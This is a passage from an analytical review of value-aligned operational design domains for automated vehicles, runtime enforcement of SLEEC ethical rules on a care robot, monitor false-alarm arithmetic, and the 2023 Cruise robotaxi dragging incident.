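Rakow and Schwammberger suggest sorting a car's options into rough classes, from morally very good to bad, with a confidence value for each classification. If the confidence is too low, the car should pass the decision to a human or another stakeholder. But a sudden flood also gives the car's sensors very little time, so the car may have to decide without enough confidence and with nobody available to help. Rakow and Schwammberger leave it to designers to identify such cases.

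### Goals that the vehicle may sacrifice

Two years later, the same two researchers developed the idea further with three colleagues, in the paper that contains the example of the intimidated cyclist. Rakow and colleagues define a *value-aligned ODD* (VODD), which has two parts:

- The *scope of autonomy* is a hierarchy of goals that the vehicle may sacrifice by itself, according to their importance. Goals on the same level have no order, though developers may add one later, for instance by learning from users' feedback.
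- The *domain* consists of entry conditions, invariants and exit conditions. An invariant must hold for as long as the vehicle is inside. Each condition has a required level of confidence, and each exit condition also names who takes over, such as the driver, a remote operator or another piece of software. The vehicle can also move from one VODD into another.

A vehicle may not trade off a goal that is outside the scope of its VODD. In the weighted sum from the previous section, punctuality could make up for a small loss of safety. But a vehicle whose VODD lists only emissions, travel time and traffic flow may not give up any safety to be punctual.

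A VODD supplements the ordinary ODD. Inside the ODD, the vehicle uses it to choose between options that are all technically feasible. At the edge of the ODD, the vehicle is also supposed to use it in situations nobody foresaw. This seems much harder, because somebody has to write the goals and conditions beforehand.

### When a choice counts as a conflict

The vehicle also needs a definition of conflict, which Rakow and colleagues take from earlier work by Damm and others in epistemic game theory. This theory models what agents believe as well as what they want. An agent faces a conflict when, given its beliefs, it cannot identify a *dominant strategy*, meaning one that satisfies its goals better than every alternative.

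In the paper's simplest example, two cars reach a narrow stretch of road at the same time. Each has the goals of proceeding and avoiding a collision. For either car, the possible results are:

| | The other car waits | The other car drives |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Proceeds safely | Collision |
| Wait | Safe, but delayed | Safe, but delayed |

Driving is better if the other car waits, and waiting is better if it drives, so neither strategy is dominant. If the other driver stops and flashes her headlights, the car can disregard the case in which she drives, and driving becomes the best choice. Her signal resolves the conflict without changing either car's goals.

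The car may have misread the signal. If the other driver was flashing her lights at somebody else, there is still a conflict, but the car doesn't detect it. Rakow and colleagues call this an actual conflict that is not believed. The intimidated cyclist is another example, since the car that passes her doesn't detect that anything is wrong. Software that looks for conflicts among the car's own beliefs can't find this kind.

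To model a conflict between values, Rakow and colleagues add an imaginary agent called E, whose goals are the vehicle's moral and social obligations. Unlike another driver, who can block the road, E can't stop the vehicle from doing anything, so the vehicle can always ignore E. They have no general answer to how often it may do so before it counts as misaligned. As an approximation, they suggest rules such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. A monitor could easily check this rule, but a car on a 100-kilometre trip could satisfy it by driving economically through 51 kilometres of empty countryside and then speeding past people's houses.

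### The highway example

The paper describes one VODD in detail, for a car on a highway whose driver has agreed to let the trip take up to 20% longer.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goals, in no order | Lower emissions, shorter travel time, smooth traffic flow |
| Entry condition | The car does not plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds |
| Invariants | The car is on the highway in normal traffic, does not plan to leave within 30 seconds, and is travelling to location Z |
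| First exit condition | With 85% confidence, the trip will exceed the driver's 20% tolerance. The car asks the driver what to do |
| Second exit condition | With 70% confidence, the car must leave the highway within 30 seconds. It transfers control |

Suppose a truck ahead is slowly overtaking another truck. The car can close up and pass as soon as possible, which saves time, or slow down early, which saves fuel and leaves room for others to merge. Because the three goals are not ranked, two cars could make opposite choices and both comply with the VODD. The VODD limits which values the car may trade against each other but doesn't determine the result.

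The gap between the 60-second limit for entering the domain and the 30-second limit for staying in it keeps the car from leaving as soon as it enters. At 120 km/h, the car enters only if its planned exit is at least 2 kilometres away, and the invariant holds until the exit is 1 kilometre away. If both limits were 30 seconds, small changes in the estimated time to the exit could make the car enter and leave the domain repeatedly. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes the same risk of rapid switching near the boundary of an ordinary ODD.

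The first exit condition depends on a forecast. Suppose the trip should take 60 minutes, so the driver's limit is 72. The car learns of a traffic jam and now predicts a normal distribution of arrival times with a mean of 74 minutes and a standard deviation of 4. The limit is half a standard deviation below the mean:

(72 − 74) ÷ 4 = −0.5

The chance of exceeding the limit is therefore about 69%. This is below 85%, so the car continues without asking, even though its mean forecast is two minutes over the limit. The mean would have to rise to about 76 minutes before the car asked. Drivers have less say when the car's forecasts are less precise. With a standard deviation of 1 minute and the same mean of 74, the chance of exceeding the limit would be about 98%, and the car would ask straight away.

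The threshold also reflects how bad it is to ask the driver needlessly compared with failing to ask when the trip does run over. A threshold of 85% makes sense if a needless question is nearly six times as bad as a missed one (0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7). Many drivers would probably consider the missed question worse, since answering takes a few seconds and being late for a hospital appointment can be serious. With a threshold of 50%, the two mistakes would count equally, and the car would ask at 69%. The second exit condition treats a needless transfer of control as more than twice as bad as a missed one (0.70 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 2.3), which is a strange preference for a car that is about to leave its domain. The paper gives no reasons for either figure, although choosing them means deciding how much the driver's limit matters.

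The example also leaves unclear who should take over if the jam means that traffic is no longer normal. An invariant then fails, but neither exit condition covers this. Rakow and colleagues want to define terms such as "normal traffic" with formal scenarios, but have not done so for this example.

### Asking in time

In the architecture that Rakow and colleagues propose, the software that plans manoeuvres uses a database of VODDs, which developers write before the car goes into service. Another component checks for conflicts. If the active VODD covers a conflict, the car resolves it according to the hierarchy of goals. If not, a transfer component estimates the latest time an answer would still be useful, prepares a fallback manoeuvre, and sends the question to whoever is specified in the exit condition.

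Say the car is travelling at 120 km/h and will reach a junction 2 kilometres ahead in 60 seconds. Staying on the highway would now almost certainly exceed the driver's tolerance for delay, but the only detour goes through a quiet village. If the car needs 20 seconds to change lanes and slow down, the driver has 40 seconds to answer. If the driver doesn't answer, the fallback could be to stay on the highway and accept the delay.

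The question has to come with an explanation. The paper builds this explanation from the same three elements as its model of conflict: a goal (arriving within 72 minutes), a belief (the jam will add 20 minutes) and a possible action (driving through the village). The explanation should also suit the recipient, since a remote operator who has just connected knows less about the trip than the driver does.

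If the driver is asleep or doesn't notice the question, the car uses the fallback. Developers therefore still have to choose in advance between punctuality and the villagers' peace, at least for drivers who don't answer. The less often people answer, the more the car's behaviour depends on the fallback.

The car would also record new and unresolved conflicts for the authorities that write traffic rules. Rakow and colleagues have not built any of this and report no tests of a VODD. They leave open what it means in general to act on a hierarchy of goals, how to adapt a vehicle when the rules change, and how to tell when a vehicle has failed morally.

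### Comparing the road with the document

Every condition in a VODD assumes that the vehicle notices when it stops holding. Engineers have worked on this for ordinary ODDs. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, use the example of an automated truck that may travel between logistics centres on motorways and slip roads, but not in heavy snowfall. To respond to a snowstorm, the truck has to do three things:

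1. Classify the conditions correctly, including how heavily it is snowing.
2. Compare the result with the permitted conditions and recognise an ODD exit.
3. Carry out a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition.

The manufacturer needs evidence for each step. Loba and colleagues' general framework originally covered only the first two, and they added the third while working through the example. Without the third step, the truck could detect the snowstorm and keep driving.

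After the truck goes into service, the manufacturer should track how often it fails to recognise heavy snow and how often its manoeuvres succeed. If the truck misses heavy snow too often, the manufacturer can change the sensors or narrow the ODD. The truck can't measure its own misses, because its log will show light snow whenever it fails to recognise heavy snow, so somebody has to compare the log with another source, such as a weather station.

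If the monitor misses an exit from the domain, there may be no visible effect for a long time. The vehicle may still steer and brake normally but no longer be able to stop safely if a component fails. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, whether it then reaches a safe stop could be "a matter of luck".

Monitors also need to recognise many different conditions, and training separate software for each is expensive. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether *vision-language models*, AI models that interpret images according to written instructions, could recognise ODD conditions without special training. They collected 2,320 pictures, ten for each of 232 concepts, including road markings, weather and hard-to-read signs, and compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick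 and Molmo. The most effective instructions divided the work among several imaginary experts, such as one for weather and one for signs, and gave each definitions and a sequence of reasoning steps. The weather expert, for instance, looks for precipitation, then identifies its type and estimates its intensity.

The researchers labelled each picture in their own collection with only its main concept, so they could measure how often a model found that concept but not how often it reported something that wasn't there. They measured these false reports on a different set of images. Most of the pictures in their own collection show daytime scenes.

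This approach lets a developer add a condition by writing a definition. In principle, the developer could add "funeral procession" as easily as "hail". However, Ünal and colleagues did not test conditions like funeral processions, and they left out moving objects such as pedestrians and vehicles.

### A domain learned from data

The conditions in the document may also differ from those the software has learned to handle. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), some ODD monitors check variables such as the state of the vehicle, while others check ranges and distributions of data, and the boundaries they check do not always match. A motorway with temporary orange lane markings may be inside the written domain but look unlike anything in the training data. Detecting unfamiliar inputs like this is called *out-of-distribution detection*.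 *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats it as the way to tell when a system has left its ODD, but notes that a learned model of the ODD is only an approximation.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the whole domain from recorded data. Each recorded set of conditions serves as an anchor point. For new conditions x, the method calculates a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 for how close they are to each anchor, then combines the scores:

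α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If x scores 0.6 for one anchor, 0.5 for another and 0 for the rest, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The conditions count as inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold. Engineers use held-back records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar conditions, for example 10%.

The researchers tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose correct domain they already knew. They used 622,110 records for the part that handles vertical movement and 385,925 for the horizontal part. With the threshold set for 10% wrong exclusions, more than 99% of the test conditions the method placed inside the domain were actually inside it. But the method recognised only 59% of the conditions inside the domain for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the records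 didn't cover large areas of the correct domain. A monitor using this boundary would rarely let the system operate outside its domain but would often stop it unnecessarily.

A simpler method, the *convex hull*, draws the tightest envelope without dents around all the records. When Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical data, the convex hull still included 55% of the test points in that region, while their method included 4%. Their method's share fell to 0.55% after they gave it points from the region as counterexamples. Their score also drops gradually as conditions move away from the anchors, so a system could warn its operator before reaching the boundary.

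Christensen and colleagues stress that the result shows where data are plentiful, not which conditions are safe. Unsafe conditions that appear in the records stay inside the domain. This is an even bigger problem for a moral boundary. If the records come from drivers who usually pass cyclists too closely, the learned domain will include close passes. Someone would have to mark those passes as counterexamples, because the records don't identify them.

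### From a score to a probability

A VODD requires a level of confidence, such as 85%, but the score α is not a probability. In the vertical aircraft data, for instance, the threshold on α for 10% wrong exclusions was 0.9923.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a *Bayesian network* to calculate a probability for a car that parks itself. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that influence it. This one combines the uncertainty of the obstacle-detection software, the quality of the training and test data, and current conditions such as fog, rain and speed. Rain counts as heavy from 7.7 millimetres per hour, and fog is in the densest category when visibility is below 60 metres.

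Here is a small version with invented figures. The software detects 98% of pedestrians in light rain and 80% in heavy rain, and the sensors indicate a 70% probability that the rain is heavy. The overall probability of detecting a pedestrian is then

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.854

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated their network in a driving simulator but gave no figures for how accurate its confidence values were. Experts typically supply the initial probabilities, which simulations can later correct.

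The researchers also used simulation data to refine the boundaries of the ODD, but the rules this produced contradict each other. For the same lighting, visibility and sun angle, one rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. Rain and speed are easy to measure, and a reader can see the error in the list, but mistakes in a learned moral boundary would be harder to spot.

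### Stand-ins for moral conditions

No sensor measures fear, courtesy or fairness, so to monitor a moral condition, a vehicle needs a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. The proxy for the cyclist's fear could combine how close and how fast the vehicle passes with how much water is on the road. For smooth traffic flow, one of the goals in the highway example, it could be how often the cars behind have to brake.

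A proxy will be wrong in some cases, because cyclists differ in how much room they want. It can also become less reliable once a car is designed around it. Human drivers leave varying amounts of room, often more than they have to. If the minimum is 1.5 metres, software that saves time wherever allowed could leave exactly that much on every pass, so cyclists would get the minimum much more often than before.

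Even a quantity that seems purely technical, such as whether a person is on the track ahead of a train, can raise a moral problem when the detector works better for some people than for others. In an invented example from Wiesbrock, a detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the requirement, although the detector misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock argues that the limit should apply to each group separately. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets this limit, engineers would need about 300 million test cases for each group without a miss.

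### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if exits are rare. Suppose a car is outside its domain in 1 moment out of 10,000. Its monitor detects 95% of those moments and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million moments:

- The car is outside its domain 100 times, and the monitor raises 95 correct alarms.
- The car is inside its domain 999,900 times, and the monitor raises 9,999 false alarms.

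The share of alarms that are real is

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

If the monitor checks once a second, it raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Stopping each time would make the car useless and probably dangerous, and a driver warned that often would soon ignore every warning.

The calculation also matters for the thresholds in a VODD. After a single alarm from this monitor, the car's confidence that it has left its domain should be below 1%, so one alarm would never meet the 85% threshold in the highway example, or even the 70% one. For one alarm to meet the 85% threshold at the same detection rate, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about 1 of every 60,000 moments. A developer who mistook the 95% detection rate for the confidence would make the car hand over control at every alarm.

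One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If the monitor's errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in a million moments, and the monitor would still detect about 86% of exits that last at least three moments. But the errors usually aren't independent, because a dirty lens or a low sun can cause camera errors for minutes at a time. Combining different kinds of sensors helps. The car can also respond in proportion, for example by slowing down or leaving more room after the first alarm and handing over only if the alarms continue.

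All these remedies depend on knowing how often the monitor is wrong. Engineers can check the truck's snowfall readings against a weather station's, but they would have to ask cyclists about many passes, including those that set off no alarm, to check how well it detects a cyclist's fear.

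## A care robot held to ethical rules while it runs

Rakow and colleagues have designed a value-aligned ODD but not built one, and work on care robots has got further. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, software that compares a robot's situation with nine written ethical rules and makes the robot respond as they require. The robot would work in a rehabilitation centre, helping patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. It can count repetitions through its camera, bring meals, call a nurse, and receive heart rate and glucose readings from a patient's smartwatch.

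SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A *SLEEC rule* consists of a default response and ordered exceptions to it. The rules limit how the robot pursues its goals, such as getting a patient through a training session, but do not set those goals.

### From principles to rules

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, introduced SLEEC rules because principles such as dignity are too general for a machine to act on. They want users, carers, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others to write the rules together in five stages. Their example is a robot that helps people get dressed at home.

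1. *Principles.* The group lists the principles that matter in this setting, drawing on moral philosophy, law, professional codes and local customs. For the dressing robot, they include autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
2. *Capabilities.* The group chooses something concrete to stand for each principle and matches it to what the robot can do. Following instructions can stand for autonomy, and the robot can recognise speech and control the curtains. This gives a simple rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
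3. *Concerns.* The group looks for ways in which the rule could do harm. If the user is undressed, people outside may see in.
4. *Conflicts.* Autonomy now conflicts with privacy. The group decides that privacy matters more here and adds an exception: if the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why.
5. *Reassessment.* The exception may cause new problems, because a user whose robot refuses an instruction may become very upset. The group adds another exception, under which the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed. It then goes back to looking for concerns.

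Each exception contains a moral judgement that other people might not share. A user with dementia could be distressed now and mortified later, and a different group might have the robot call a carer instead. Townsend and colleagues claim only that discussion makes the result more legitimate, not that it will settle such disagreements. They also accept that nobody can be sure of having found every exception, so the group stops when further refinement adds nothing relevant.

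### One rule and seven patients

De Sanctis and colleagues write their rules in a fixed form. An optional *scope* limits a rule to a context, such as training time. An if-then statement gives the default response, and any number of exceptions can follow, each beginning with "unless". A response can have a delay, or a deadline with a substitute response in case the robot misses it. At mealtimes, for instance, the robot must gently wake a sleeping patient within five minutes or else alert a nurse.

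The rule for training time has three exceptions:

- *If* the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after one minute,
- *unless* the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages the patient,
- *unless* it has already encouraged the patient, in which case it asks on its screen how the patient wants to continue,
- *unless* the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case it announces that the session is suspended and alerts the nurse.

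The order of the exceptions matters. De Sanctis and colleagues take their logic from Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. Call the condition of the default response C₀ and the conditions of the exceptions C₁, C₂ and C₃. The response to exception *i* applies when

C₀ and C₁ and … and Cᵢ are true, and Cᵢ₊₁ is false

The final exception has nothing after it, so it applies when all the conditions are true. De Sanctis and colleagues summarise this as the last true exception taking priority, but the formula also requires every earlier exception to be true. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a related rule language without this requirement, in which the last true exception always applies. The table compares the two readings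 for patients who have stopped exercising and should have done ten repetitions.

| Patient | Response in SLEEC@run.time | Response if the last true exception always applies |
|---|---|---|
| Did all ten | Next exercise after a minute | The same |
| Stopped after six | Encouragement | The same |
| Stopped after six despite encouragement | Question on the screen | The same |
| Stopped after six despite encouragement, with a painful knee | Session suspended, nurse alerted | The same |
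| Stopped after six with a painful knee, no encouragement yet | Encouragement | Session suspended, nurse alerted |
| Did all ten, now has a painful knee | Next exercise after a minute | Session suspended, nurse alerted |
| Did all ten after encouragement | Next exercise after a minute | Question on the screen |

De Sanctis and colleagues intended the robot to encourage a patient before it checks for physical problems, in order to avoid unnecessary interruptions and to distinguish pain from a temporary lack of motivation. The robot therefore encourages a patient who stops after six repetitions with a painful knee. Many physiotherapists would probably ask about the knee first. The intention doesn't explain why a patient who has done everything and is now in pain should get another exercise.

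The other reading handles both painful knees better, but it gives an odd result for the patient who needed encouragement and then finished, because there is nothing left to ask about. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to know which reading the software uses. The curtain example would not show the difference, because a highly distressed user gets the default response anyway.

De Sanctis and colleagues add that the robot's ordinary software, not the SLEEC rules, should handle severe physical problems. This is sensible for a collapse or chest pain, but someone still has to decide when a painful knee counts as severe.

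### Steering the robot back

De Sanctis and colleagues describe the robot, its surroundings and the people around it as moving through an *ethics state space*, which includes only the features of a situation that matter ethically. The space has three regions:

- In the *ethics-respectful* region, none of the rules' conditions hold. A patient is exercising, for example, and nobody is asking the robot for anything.
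- In the *ethics-critical* region, the conditions of at least one rule hold. The robot has to do something, and doing it returns the system to the ethics-respectful region.
- In the *ethics-disregarding* region, the system's behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back. It can get there because it has no rules, because the rules leave something out, or because the robot fails to do what they require.

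A car that leaves its ODD hands over control or stops. But the care robot usually keeps running and corrects its behaviour, much as a car going too fast for its ODD can slow down. Some of the robot's responses resemble a fallback, since a nurse takes over when it suspends a session.

The critical region also includes much more than ethical problems. When a patient is ready for lunch, the condition of a mealtime rule becomes true, so the system is in the critical region until the robot has brought the food. This robot will enter its critical region many times a day, whereas a car should rarely leave its ODD.

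Calling the region ethics-respectful assumes that the rules are complete. Suppose another patient walks past half dressed while the robot's camera is on during a training session. None of the nine rules covers bystanders on camera, so no rule's condition becomes true and the software corrects nothing. By the paper's definition, this gap in the rules can put the system in the ethics-disregarding region, but the software can't distinguish that from a session with no ethical problem. The rules work like a permissive ODD, which allows anything its writers did not mention.

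### How the software makes the robot respond

*Runtime enforcement* goes further than monitoring by changing or blocking a system's actions so that they satisfy a specification. SLEEC@run.time does this in a loop that engineers call MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with knowledge that the steps share. When a patient stops after six repetitions, the loop runs as follows:

1. *Monitor.* The software reads the count from the robot's camera system and converts it into the statement that the patient did too few repetitions.
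2. *Analyse.* It passes the changed condition to a formal model of the rules, which determines which rule and which exception apply.
3. *Plan.* The model returns the required response, in this case encouragement.
4. *Execute.* Another component translates "encourage" into tasks, such as speaking a sentence. The robot's own software carries them out in place of whatever it had planned.

The conversion in the monitoring step needs thresholds. In the formal model, a room counts as too warm at 26°C but not at 25.9°C. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. This suits words like "distressed", which come in degrees, but the robot must still decide whether to open the curtains.

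The formal model is an *abstract state machine*, which describes a program mathematically as a set of rules of the form "if this condition holds, make these changes". At each step, the software applies all the rules at once. Engineers can add statements that must always be true, such as that the robot is never required to open and close the same door at the same time.

The order of priority in the execution step could cause a problem in an emergency. If the robot's ordinary software has planned to call a doctor and the rules then require encouragement, the encouragement would replace the call. De Sanctis and colleagues require the robot to be in a state where it can safely change what it is doing, but they don't describe any priority for emergencies.

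The rules are in a file separate from the rest of the robot's software, and an administrator can load a new version while the robot is in service. If the centre noticed that patients with painful knees were getting another exercise, it could correct the rule without reprogramming the robot. De Sanctis and colleagues also suggest adapting the rules to the values of individual patients. But a careless edit could remove a patient's protection during a session, so a centre would need to control who may change the file.

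### Checking the rules against one another

People from different professions can easily write rules that contradict each other. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translated rules into logic so that a program could search for four kinds of fault:

- *Conflict*: in some situation, the robot cannot obey all the rules.
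- *Redundancy*: a rule adds nothing to the others.
- *Restrictiveness*: the rules prevent the robot from doing its job.
- *Insufficiency*: the rules permit something that the writers wanted to prevent.

In nine case studies, teams that included lawyers, ethicists, psychologists and engineers used the program to check 233 rules and found 62 problems. The program traces each problem to the rules that cause it, so people without technical training can help fix it.

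Calinescu and colleagues give an example of two rules that can conflict. A robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the resident falls and doesn't agree to a call, the robot must not call for four minutes. If the resident falls at 12:00 and refuses a call, and the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01, the robot has to call by 12:03 but may not call until 12:04.

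Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute as one solution, which would let the robot call in time. But it would also shorten the protection for residents who refuse help when there is no fire. An exception for smoke would resolve the conflict without weakening anybody's refusal. When the program shows that two rules are incompatible, people have to decide which one should take priority.

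A conflict can also arise when a patient's wishes change. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors when the patient's consent changes to partial tracking. The new consent rules out the monitoring, but stopping it would conflict with the goal of watching the patient's health, so the controller gets stuck. A centre that adapts rules to each patient would need to repeat the checks after every change. Troquard and colleagues proved that working out what a set of rules requires is very hard in the worst case, though the sets published so far are small.

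A check for insufficiency can find only what the writers have described as undesirable. It would detect the problem with the painful knee if they had stated that the robot must never give another exercise to a patient in pain. Without that statement, the training rule is consistent.

### The experts' criticisms

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts about their rules, one at a time, and revised the rules along the way. All four were computer scientists who had published on SLEEC rules, and the researchers chose them partly for convenience. They found the rules generally clear and correct but asked for several changes:

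- One expert proposed a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. The robot now encourages them, unless they prefer to exercise in silence.
- The experts disagreed about the rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected autonomy, while another saw it as a legal requirement that does not promote autonomy. The researchers followed the latter.
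- Three experts helped to revise the rule for starting a session, which has to balance privacy against heat when a patient wants the door closed in a warm room.

The published version of the rule for starting a session still seems to contain a mistake. It requires the robot to ask for permission to keep the door open, unless it has *not* asked, in which case it does nothing. Taken literally, this means a robot that hasn't asked yet would never ask. The "not" may be a misprint that isn't in the software, but it shows that careful readers can easily miss a reversed condition.

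Townsend and colleagues wanted users and carers to help write the rules, but the four interviews included no patients, nurses or physiotherapists, who might well have noticed what happens to a patient with a painful knee. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may be incomplete and that the experts' opinions were subjective.

### What the tests measured

To test the software, the researchers generated 750 cases with random combinations of conditions and worked out from the rules what the robot should do in each. The software's response matched the expected one every time. A small wheeled robot stood in for the care robot, and a test program supplied the conditions directly, so camera or microphone errors could not affect the results.

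De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that their approach is effective at enforcing ethical principles. Their results support the narrower claim that the software applies the nine rules correctly when it has correct information. When a test case described a patient who had done all ten repetitions and was in pain, the software passed by choosing the expected response, which was to move to the next exercise after a minute. The researchers report no runs with enforcement switched off, so their results don't show how many violations the robot would have committed without it.

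The evidence on speed is stronger. The robot received its instruction an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and never more than 104 milliseconds after. The formal model took only 1.68 milliseconds of this, and passing messages and preparing data took most of the rest. A delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference to a patient resting between exercises, but a car at 100 km/h would travel nearly 3 metres in that time.

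The researchers also ran 5,500 cases on 110 artificial rule sets, with 10 to 60 rules per set and up to 20 clauses per rule. The model's running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. The largest published example they found had 39 rules for a car, and the model took 15 milliseconds on average for a set of about that size. They warn that all these tests used a single arrangement of computers, and that the first cases in each run were slower because the software was still starting up.

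Finally, De Sanctis and colleagues tested the training rule on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed an exercise and, when the conditions were met, asked on its screen whether the user wanted to rest, stop or continue. The researchers report that it responded correctly, but they did not test the other eight rules on it. The prototype cannot handle time limits yet, so ARI could not enforce the minute's rest that patients get under the rule before the next exercise.

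## Robotaxis at the edge: stopping, pulling over and handing over

Most tests of the care robot's software supplied it with correct information. A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, has to act in traffic on whatever data its sensors provide. When it can't continue normally, it usually stops, pulls over or asks a human for help. Investigators in the United States have documented cases of each response going wrong.

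### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

Most of the public details come from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. It includes a technical review by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the timelines in the filing and judged the car more harshly than Exponent did. In the table, time zero is the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

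| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the next one | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of a Nissan with a human driver | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
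| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends its first braking command | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. The collision software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to locate the impact. The car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a milder response, which was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so after stopping it set off again to find a place to stop.

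After a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a pedestrian, so it could have done better without recognising her as a person. The car stopped dragging her only because her body resisted its movement and made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Nothing in Exponent's review suggests that the car had left its technical ODD. It was travelling below the 25 mph limit on a city street, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car also ran its fallback, a pullover that Cruise had designed to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic.

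California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two reasons: the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it, and Cruise had not disclosed the pullover at a meeting the day after the collision. Cruise's lawyers concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video for regulators, but that connection problems probably interfered and nobody described the dragging aloud.

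Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems and describes a software update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that the defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo, now the leading American robotaxi company, drives more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet of that size running the old software would have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

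### A condition for staying still

A moral limit on where the car operates would probably not have prevented the dragging, because a limit strict enough to exclude this street would exclude most of the city. A limit on the car's conduct could have prevented it, by requiring the car to stay still after hitting anything that may be a person until a human has checked where everybody is. Koopman recommends much the same, including a check under the car.

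The car could have followed this rule with the information it had. It detected the collision, and it already treated unidentified objects as people, so the mistake about the side of the impact would not have mattered. The rule would still need exceptions, for example if the car is on fire or on a railway crossing.

Koopman also criticises the car's behaviour before the collision. It more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. California requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. A second condition could therefore forbid the car from accelerating towards anyone in its lane.

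Engineers could arrive at both rules without mentioning morality, and Cruise seems to have done so for the first in its software update. But the history of the pullover shows why it helps to write the reasons down. Before August 2023, San Francisco officials had documented dozens of cases in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly and obstructed traffic, and emergency crews had warned of delays, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Koopman suspects that such criticism influenced Cruise's design. Moving out of the lane helps the people behind the car, who may include an ambulance crew, but a person underneath the car is safer if it stays still. If Cruise had recorded whom the pullover was meant to protect, someone might have asked whether it could hurt anyone else.

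A car that leaves its domain is no longer permitted to drive, but it is still in the street, and what it does next affects the people there. The choice of fallback is therefore a moral decision, which the company makes in advance for every car in its fleet.

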